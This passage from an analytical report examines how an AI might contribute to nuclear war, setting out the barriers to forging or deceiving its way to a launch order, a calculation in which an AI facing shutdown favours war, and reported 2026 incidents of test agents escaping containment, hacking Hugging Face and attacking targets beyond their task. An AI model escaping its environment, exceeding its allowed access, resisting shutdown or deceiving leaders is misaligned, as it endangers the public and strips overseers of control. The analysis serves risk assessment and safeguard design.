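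An AI inside the network would still need a valid order, and reading files would not reveal a code that exists only on a crew's sealed card. For American land-based missiles, the two-person rule also requires two officers to turn keys in an underground control centre, and normally a second pair in another centre has to do the same. Software can't turn a key, so the AI would have to convince the crews that its order was real.

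Some systems have fewer of these barriers. For example, silo crews do not have to act on orders sent through Russia's Perimeter system, so a false order would pass through fewer human checks.

Workshop participants also raised the possibility that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch, which would be welcome if the launch was a mistake. But a government that suspected an AI could block its missiles would have the same reason to fire them early as if it had found a hacker in its command network.

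### Why the chain would probably break

Suppose an AI had to complete six steps to cause a nuclear launch by hacking. It would have to reach the isolated network, work there undetected, obtain valid codes, send a correct order, get the crews to act on it, and finish before anyone countermanded it. If it had a 10% chance of completing each step after completing the previous ones, its chance of success would be one in a million per attempt (0.1⁶).

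That estimate could be far too low if the AI were much better at this than anyone expected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is capable enough to have a 90% probability of success at each of the six steps. The overall chance of a launch is then about 1 in 190 (0.01 × 0.9⁶), and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case of an extremely capable attacker. Making the codes a little harder to steal would hardly change the overall chance.

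A step that software is bad at would help much more. If even the extremely capable AI had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the crews to act, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 170,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is worth keeping steps that people must carry out by hand, even if every digital lock seems secure. The example also suggests that replacing crews with automatic equipment could remove the most important barrier against advanced AI.

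### A real order based on false evidence

An AI that deceived the president into ordering a launch would not have to defeat the codes or the two-person rule, because they establish only that the order came from him.

| Barrier | If an AI forges the order | If an AI deceives the president |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | It has to get inside | It can stay outside, because leaders also rely on news, calls and intelligence reports |
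| Codes | It has to obtain valid ones | The president supplies valid ones |
| Two-person rule | It has to fool both officers | Both officers receive a genuine order |
| Physical action by crews | It has to make crews act on a false order | Crews carry out the order as trained |

Deception would still face other obstacles. If a convincing fake video showed an enemy leader declaring war, satellites and radars would still show no attack, and the president's advisers might doubt the video. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes two kinds of disinformation, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). "Soft" disinformation is messages about an enemy that lead decision-makers to think a strike is necessary, while "hard" disinformation is manipulated technical data or signals.

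Hard disinformation would be more convincing, but to produce it the AI would have to break into protected sensor networks, where it would face many of the same barriers. Soft disinformation doesn't require access to those networks, but it gives a president a much weaker reason to launch. As in the earlier example of the fake speech, its most dangerous effect might be to make a president believe an accidental false alarm.

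The AI Frontiers commentary reports that AI-generated material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. Sharing a false image carries little risk for a leader, so these cases are poor evidence of how leaders would treat a false report of an attack. They do show that fabricated material can reach a leader without first passing through staff whose job is to check it.

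An AI could also try to deceive many people and would need only some of them to believe it. If a forged report had a 1 in 100 chance of fooling each official who saw it, and an AI sent versions to 200 officials, there would be about an 87% chance of fooling at least one. That official would then have to convince colleagues who had their own sources. Involving more people in a decision therefore gives a deceiver more targets, though the government also has more chances to catch the lie.

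### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change to kill every human being. It does not assess whether an AI would try. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

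The nuclear part of the study considered a government deliberately putting AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI gaining unauthorised control. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" in any of these cases. Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Humans are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

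The team also identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any method:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI would need much less to start a nuclear war than to cause extinction. It would not have to want extinction, or survive long enough to kill the last survivors. If it could persuade a president to launch, it would not need control over the weapons either. The study is therefore good evidence that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, though Vermeer himself calls the prospect cataclysmic. It provides almost no evidence about how likely such a war is.

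The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the full report is more worrying than Vermeer's article. It says the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and describes them as unlikely to cause extinction only because people would probably survive a single nuclear winter.

The Observatory mainly objects that an AI could take control of humanity without killing everyone. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%. But Germany already had an army in the Netherlands that could enforce its orders, and an AI that had destroyed many cities might have little left to control. The comparison better supports the claim that an AI seeking power would threaten nuclear war than the claim that it would start one.

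### Would an AI have a reason to start a war?

AI systems run in data centres that need electricity, cooling, replacement chips and staff, and a large nuclear war would destroy or disrupt much of this. An AI with almost any long-term goal would therefore have good reason to avoid such a war. This argument is persuasive for present systems, provided that the AI understands its situation and plans well.

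An AI that depended on people to keep it running would have a reason to avoid nuclear war. That reason would be weaker if the AI could maintain itself, for instance by controlling robots that ran power stations and made chips. It might also disappear if the AI expected people to shut it down. Suppose an AI can pursue its aims only while it keeps running. If it has a 30% chance of surviving under human control and a 5% chance of surviving a nuclear war, it will do better by keeping the peace. If people are about to switch it off and its chance of survival without a war falls to 1%, a war gives it a better chance.

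Rendall and colleagues describe how people and an AI could each have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. People might have to stop a dangerous AI before it became much more intelligent than they were, and the AI might anticipate this. This supports the idea that an AI might resist shutdown, but starting a nuclear war would usually be a bad way to do so. They also suggest that the AI could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running, either of which would preserve the industry it depended on.

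A nuclear crisis might be more useful to an AI than a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think an AI could break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Panda notes that in catalytic scenarios the third party sometimes wants only a crisis, such as one that draws a powerful ally into a dispute. An AI might similarly provoke a crisis so that two governments preparing to fight each other would pay less attention to it. It could easily misjudge the outcome, because neither it nor the governments would fully control the crisis.

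This reasoning does not apply to an AI controlled by people who want a war. Damage to data centres would not deter a terrorist group, and the AI would only need to follow instructions. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop heard that hackers can bypass the safeguards of supposedly secure models almost instantly. The group would still face the barriers to a launch, and it would probably have less computing power than a government or a large AI company.

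Researchers disagree about how likely an AI is to seek power for itself. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. An AI pursuing a goal unrelated to nuclear weapons could also cause a nuclear crisis by attacking the wrong computer.

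### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

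Nobody has reported that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were trying to solve the test, and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

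The incident weakens the argument that AI has no reason to want a nuclear crisis and so will not cause one. The agents had no apparent quarrel with Hugging Face but attacked it because doing so was useful for their task. A future agent might enter a military network for an equally trivial reason. The incident also shows that many agents can work together on something their developer never approved.

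The Hugging Face hack does not show that agents can enter nuclear systems. Hugging Face exists to exchange files and software with outsiders over the internet, whereas nuclear command networks are meant to keep outsiders out. The agents did not have to obtain sealed codes or convince two officers to turn keys. Outside investigators also examined only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July.

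Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of a test. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly. As in the OpenAI case, none of the reported targets was a nuclear system.

### Cyber tests and persuasion experiments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off. According to The Next Web in September 2026, the model successfully attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

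The result suggests that a more capable model may be more likely to exceed its instructions successfully, at least without the filters. The result is weaker evidence about real networks. Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that recognised the simulation might attack targets it would leave alone in reality, or it might behave better than it would elsewhere. The targets were also simulated computers with no nuclear role, so the test did not measure how secure real nuclear networks are or whether any model could obtain a launch order.

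Evidence about persuasion matters more for the route that avoids codes and locks, in which an AI persuades people to act. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People therefore cannot assume that they would easily resist an argument just because it comes from a machine.

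But donating to charity is a small decision that people can make alone. A president considering a nuclear launch would know that millions could die, and would normally hear from several advisers with access to other evidence. Even a much more persuasive AI can also fail to persuade most people. If a canvasser convinced 2 people in 100, an AI three times as effective would still fail with 94. The experiment did not involve military officers or classified information, and it gives no estimate of how often an AI could persuade someone to use a nuclear weapon. It is more relevant to an AI trying to influence a junior analyst over many conversations, with nobody else listening.

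### Telling an accident from an attack

A government attacked by a rogue AI might think that another government had ordered the attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after an attack on Hugging Face ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed the incident the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Leaders might have minutes to decide who was responsible for an intrusion into a nuclear command network, according to American and Chinese security experts whose proposals appear in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times).

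One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, wants only people to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems. Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals.

A ban would discourage governments from giving AI systems such missions, but it would not stop an escaped agent or one controlled by a terrorist group. The hotline could help in those cases, because a president could call his rival and deny ordering the attack. But the rival would have to decide whether to believe him, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

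Officials can practise responding to attacks by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by such agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the President. In a real attack, the government of the country the agents came from might not know that its agents were responsible. During the first week after the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a US president could have sincerely but wrongly told a rival leader that no American AI was involved.

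## How close human decisions have come to nuclear war without AI

People have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 and have used them in one war, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They have come close to using them again several times, without any involvement from AI. Any danger that AI creates adds to this existing danger.

A person could start a nuclear war in four main ways. A leader could decide that the benefits of a nuclear strike outweighed the harms, as President Truman did in 1945. A government losing a conventional war could turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Leaders could misjudge an opponent, for example by expecting it to back down when it was about to fight. Or the decision could fall to someone who should not be making it, such as a president who had lost his judgement or an officer acting without orders. Real crises often combine several of these.

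### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, expecting the United States to accept them once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade, but Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead. Two weeks after the discovery, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

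Neither Kennedy nor American intelligence knew that the Soviet forces in Cuba had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads, which they could have used against an invasion. Historians still argue about whether the Soviet commander had authority to fire them without asking Moscow. An order of 27 October forbade it. But on the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, so they might not have obeyed the order during an invasion.

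### On board B-59

Also on 27 October, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried one nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know. The crew had endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower at night, searchlights blinded him. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead and fired their cannons around the submarine.

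Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment slowed him on the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

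The evidence for this account is second-hand. Ketov and the three B-59 officers who also reported the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he described the danger as hypothetical and left out his own part. He had reason to play it down because he thought the story defamed Soviet commanders. The brigade's report of December 1962 also omits the incident. The Archive's reconstruction includes no vote among three officers on whether to fire, though popular versions often do.

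Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which goes further than the evidence. The crew would still have had to prepare and fire the torpedo, and Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the loss of a ship. But a nuclear attack at sea that day would have made a wider war far more likely.

### Kargil, 1999

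India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Around a thousand soldiers died before Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton on 4 July and agreed to withdraw.

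Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Clinton who attended the meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had found signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. By his account, Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton raised the subject. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied any such preparation and wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan could not yet have delivered a nuclear weapon. Both men had something to gain from their versions, since Riedel's makes Clinton's diplomacy look more important and Musharraf's makes his own operation look less reckless.

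Analysts also disagree about how nuclear weapons affected this war. The weapons may have deterred India from widening it, but they may also have encouraged Pakistan's generals, who expected India to fear escalation, to start it. Both could be true, in which case nuclear weapons made a small war more likely but reduced the chance that it would grow into a large one.

### The 50% estimate of 2022

In late September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, US intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the southern city of Kherson. The estimate comes from journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, as reported in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Other summaries omit the condition. In a PBS interview, for example, the host said the chance had risen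 from 5% to 10% to 50%.

The 50% estimate applies only if there was an encirclement. If the chance of one was 10%, the overall probability of nuclear use by this route was only 5% (0.1 × 0.5). *An Armageddon for NATO Expansion* (2024), a blog post hostile to American policy, claims that no such encirclement was ever likely. If that is right, the overall danger was small even if the 50% estimate was correct.

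Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before anyone could surround its troops, so the absence of a nuclear strike does not show that the estimate was too high. Woodward's account is second-hand, although CNN had reported similar fears earlier in 2024. The case is still good evidence that a conventional defeat can lead a government to seriously consider using nuclear weapons, because American officials were worried enough to urge Moscow not to use them.

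### One person's decision

An American president doesn't need anyone's consent to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, gives the arguments for this before criticising it. One person can decide within minutes. If several people had to agree, an enemy might hope to paralyse the system by killing one of them. Sole authority also keeps civilians in charge, and during the Cold War several presidents held back military advisers who were more willing to use the weapons.

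Wellerstein argues that mental illness is often subtle and methodical, so he finds it misleading to imagine, as critics often do, a president who goes mad and orders an attack out of the blue. Defenders reply to these critics that officers would refuse the order. Wellerstein also worries about a sane president who makes a terrible decision in a crisis, perhaps encouraged by aggressive advisers. Officers would find that order much harder to refuse, since it would have a plausible reason and might come from a war plan that their own lawyers considered legal.

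In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Few people would want each missile crew to judge whether the president is sane, but Wellerstein asks why the law does not say who should refuse an order if defenders of the current system count on somebody to do so.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer power away from a president who cannot do the job. This could help if colleagues had already noticed the president's decline, but it would probably take too long to stop an order that forces can carry out in minutes. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order, though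 he had no legal power to block one.

Reformers have proposed formal checks on the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. A 2017 bill would have required Congress to declare war and expressly authorise a first nuclear strike. Three scientists suggested requiring the consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives, but letting the president decide alone if they couldn't be reached in time. Wellerstein notes that small groups are prone to groupthink, while members of large groups can avoid feeling responsible. Members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

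Several other states seem to involve a second person. The table draws on Wellerstein and on the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Both had to rely on scattered public information.

| State | Who may have to agree | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | The Union says defence officials could appeal to the monarch; Wellerstein says the armed forces have no discretion |
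| France | President and the head of his military staff, who holds half the codes | The Union says the president alone can give the order |
| Russia | Two of the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Whether the president must be one of them |
| China | Heads of two committees | Nothing prevents one man from heading both, as happened under Xi |
| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister | Israel publishes almost nothing about its system |
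| Pakistan | Prime minister, or a council acting by consensus | The two sources disagree |

A second person is a weak check if the leader appoints him and can dismiss him. Still, he gives the leader somebody to persuade, and on the Soviet submarine B-59 a second senior officer was enough to prevent a launch.

### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

Leaders may also hold back because they or their voters find nuclear weapons abhorrent. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this aversion the nuclear taboo and argues that it helps explain why no state has used the weapons since 1945. Others think states have followed a tradition of restraint mainly because it served their interests.

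Polls once suggested that the nuclear taboo was growing. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, but by 2015 only 46% still thought they had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Because those polls did not make people face Truman's choice, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave a representative sample of Americans a modern version of it. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to Tehran, losing 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

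About 60% approved of a president's decision to use the bomb even if it killed 2 million civilians. But Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) note in *Atomic responsiveness* that fewer, though still more than half, themselves preferred a nuclear strike to the invasion.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of the experiment, with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. The researchers varied the expected number of American deaths from 100 to 40,000 and gave some participants no number. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of troops at risk, even among people who opposed nuclear weapons. A strike that saved 8,000 troops was also more popular if it reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000.

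Participants first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Later they could choose the ground war or either strike. The researchers found that offering the larger strike could make the smaller one look like a lesser evil. With all three options available, about 64% of participants preferred the ground war, 32% the smaller strike and 5% the larger. More than a third therefore chose to kill at least 100,000 civilians in a war that the United States was expected to win anyway.

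The scenario makes a nuclear strike look unusually attractive. In most versions, participants read that it would prevent any further American deaths, which no real adviser could promise, and that the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Simpler questions produce very different answers. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) found that 81% of 802 Italians considered nuclear use always wrong. Battistelli and Farruggia think ordinary polls measure people's considered opinions, while the experiments measure a more emotional reaction. A leader in a crisis would probably be influenced by both.

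Arguments can also change people's minds. Sagan and Valentino later showed Americans competing messages about a nuclear strike. Moral and legal objections had little effect, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. But support for a strike fell when people were warned that it might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, even after they had read the counterarguments.

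Citizens do not order launches, so Smetana and colleagues surveyed people closer to government: 103 British parliamentarians, 420 US government employees and 406 British ones. In one scenario, participants read that Iran had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 civilians in an attack that included chemical weapons. Some were told that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others that 81% opposed it. Being told of public support raised the share of US employees likely to advise a nuclear strike from 34% to 57%. Among the parliamentarians, the share rose from 19% to 35%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

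The effect was smaller when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Few of the participants would ever advise a leader on nuclear use, and the government employees came from an online survey platform. The results still suggest that the taboo is weaker than the long record of non-use implies. Many people reject nuclear weapons in general but accept them when a strike seems to save their own side's soldiers. A leader who wanted to use one might find enough public support.

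### What near misses prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for over 80 years, and analysts disagree about why. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues that leaders have been cautious and safeguards have worked, so most famous close calls were not very close. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks this confidence overlooks luck, meaning outcomes that nobody controlled. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to agree with the second view. According to the National Security Archive (2024), he challenged the idea that governments can manage nuclear crises.

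The B-59 incident supports both of them. Having a second senior officer, Arkhipov, aboard was a kind of safeguard, although the Soviet navy had not put him there to restrain the captain. The blocked stairway was luck. Safeguards that nobody needed are also easy to forget. The torpedo officer might have questioned Savitsky's order if it had reached him, but a history that records only how far events went cannot show whether he would have.

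A more sceptical argument holds that survivors cannot learn much from having survived. Suppose the world has been through five serious crises. If each had a 1% chance of causing nuclear war, there was a 95% chance of avoiding war in all five. If each had a 30% chance, the figure was 17%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 85% confident in the safer one. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would see a history without one, however dangerous the crises had been. On this view, people should disregard their survival and stay at 50%.

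The argument does not fully apply to nuclear war, because RAND's researchers concluded that some people would probably survive even if every warhead exploded. If there had been a nuclear war in 1962, many historians could still have been alive in 1970 to write about it. The absence of war is therefore evidence that the risk in each crisis was not very high, but five crises are far too few to show that it was low. Even with a 10% chance of war in each, the chance of getting through all five would have been 59% (0.9⁵).

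### People and machines on the same tasks

Humans have caused nuclear crises as well as defused them, and AI has no comparable record. Officers dismissed the false alarms of the Cold War, but those alarms were dangerous because leaders had built large nuclear forces, kept many of them ready to fire and confronted one another. Khrushchev chose to send missiles to Cuba, and Pakistan's commanders chose to cross the Line of Control at Kargil.

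The officials in the Iran scenario are hard to compare with the language models in the 2026 benchmark because their tasks were different. The models looked far more restrained, recommending nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers about escalation. But the officials were responding to a chemical attack on their own troops, after their leader had publicly threatened nuclear retaliation. They also rated how likely they were to advise a strike, whereas the models had to pick one of five responses.

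When evidence is ambiguous, software can compare more readings than people can, but people usually know more about the political context. Human judgement also varies a great deal, so a government can't count on having someone like Arkhipov present. He stood on the same tower as Savitsky and saw a signal where Savitsky saw an attack.

Heat, exhaustion and fear of death do not affect a machine, which should help it resist pressure. But in Payne's games, the language model GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more readily when there was a deadline. People in the survey experiments were swayed by the mere presence of a worse option, so a list of options drafted by a machine could influence their choice without anyone intending it.

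An officer can refuse an order he thinks is wrong, although armed forces train launch crews to obey valid ones. Designers could also program a machine to refuse launch orders unless, for example, two separate sensors had confirmed an attack. The machine would apply the rule without the career concerns that might sway an officer. But a leader determined to launch could have the rule removed. If every copy ran the same software, he would need to do this only once, whereas he would have to persuade or replace human crews one by one.

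Responsibility can restrain a leader before he acts. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his explicit authority. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. Responsibility to voters can also push a leader to act, as the effect of the opinion polls on US officials suggests. A machine could follow a rule against killing civilians more consistently than any president has. But it would not be held accountable if it broke the rule, and a leader who followed its advice might feel less responsible for the deaths.

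## Estimating the risk over a century

A small annual risk of nuclear war can become a large one over a century. If the annual rate *p* never changes, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 100 years is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰*

because the world has to get through 100 years in a row, each with a chance of 1 − *p* of passing without a nuclear war. A rate of 0.1% a year gives about 10% over the century. A rate of 1% gives 63% rather than 100%, because each year's 1% applies only if no war has happened yet.

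The annual risk will almost certainly change, so the total has to be calculated by multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding war and subtracting the result from one. If the annual risk is 1% for 20 years and 0.1% for the next 80, the total is just under 25%. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years unless the risk falls. But if the annual risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the total would never exceed about 18%.

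Nobody knows the annual rate, and this uncertainty also affects the estimate for a century. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The risk over a century would be about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one, which averages to about 36%. Using the average rate of 0.55% would instead give 42%. A single average rate therefore overstates the risk over a long period.

### Counting the years without nuclear war

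The simplest way to estimate the rate is to use the record alone. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a run of 81 years. Laplace's rule says that if an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

At a constant 1.2% a year, the chance of a nuclear war over a century would be 70%. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure because the annual estimate falls with each further year without a war. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the rule gives a chance of 100/182, or 55%, for the next 100 years.

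The rule assumes that before 1945 every annual rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.6% a year and 33% over a century from the same record. The record can't show which assumption is better, and it leaves a wide range of rates possible. Some forecasters use a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in *n* years, its annual rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 81 years the limit is 3.7% a year, and a rate that high would make nuclear war within a century almost certain.

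People also disagree about what to count. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), some participants counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, some counted them as two, and some left them out because they happened during a world war. One team wrote that the choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

A worse problem is that Laplace's rule gives the same answer for any event that has not happened since 1945. It puts the chance next year of both one wartime detonation and human extinction through nuclear war at 1.2%, although extinction would require far more destruction. The rule is a reasonable check on claims that the risk is zero or that war is imminent. It does not account for AI's effect on the risk, because AI had no role in most of the 81 years since 1945.

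### Fault trees for a mistaken launch

A fault tree works in the opposite direction to an event tree. Analysts start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree in which the disaster is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to mistaken signs of an attack by the other.

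A false alarm can lead to a launch only if it looks serious, officers pass it to their leader, and the leader orders a launch before learning the truth. Barrett and colleagues estimated the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year over possible threats, and either zero or two of the more senior threat assessment conferences. They set the chance of a US-Russian crisis at 0% to 6% a year. Their most likely value is 2%, which treats the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years. They assume that a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days and that leaders will accept weaker evidence of an attack during that time.

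Most of these numbers were uncertain, so the researchers gave each a range and had a computer calculate the result for 10,000 combinations. They did this under two assumptions about how leaders behave in calm periods.

| When a leader might believe a false alarm | Mean annual rate | Median annual rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

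If the annual rate stayed the same for a century, the range in the first row would run from 2% to 99.9%. This is too wide to use the model to judge whether an inadvertent war is likely in that time.

Its weakest point is the leader's decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching because of a false warning, in 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket. For steps that have never failed, they used a formula that starts from the same assumption as Laplace's rule. For one case with no launch, the formula gives an average chance of launch of one in three, which mainly reflects a lack of data.

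The results for crises look too high for the same reason. The model's average chance of a crisis is about 2.7% a year, so a mean rate of 1% implies roughly four mistaken launches for every ten crises. The one clear example of a crisis, in 1962, ended without a mistaken launch, but one case is too little evidence to refute the estimate.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assumed that Russian systems resemble American ones and that false alarms have stayed as common as they were around 1980, because NORAD stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s. They also treated most of the inputs as independent. But a crisis might lead officers to move forces in ways that cause more false alarms, and might also make leaders more likely to believe them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends handling this with conditional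 probabilities, in which the chance of each step depends on what has already happened.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median rate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each lowered its alert level half the time, the rate would roughly halve. Reducing false alarms lowers the modeled risk by less than expected, but this is an artifact of the method, because fewer alarms provide less evidence that officers usually dismiss them. Estimates of the benefit of AI in early warning based on the model would need to correct for this.

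Fault trees for nuclear war are still rare. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman favours the method but warns that it is difficult to transfer from engineering to deterrence. He had earlier estimated that US-Russian deterrence has about a 1% chance per year of failing from any cause. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for false alarms alone is nearly as high, so either false alarms account for almost all of the risk or at least one of the estimates is wrong. RAND, which has drawn similar trees, found no sign that the US government consistently used any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

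### The forecasts of 2022 and 2024

A forecaster can consider politics, technology and personalities that a formula leaves out. FRI's 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts in various fields. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and then gave final estimates.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an FRI survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, solely about nuclear weapons. The median participant spent nine hours on it. The table shows each group's median forecast and the constant annual rate that would produce it.

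| Year and group | Event | Deadline | Median forecast | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, superforecasters | One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | End of 2030 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2022, nuclear experts | Same | End of 2030 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
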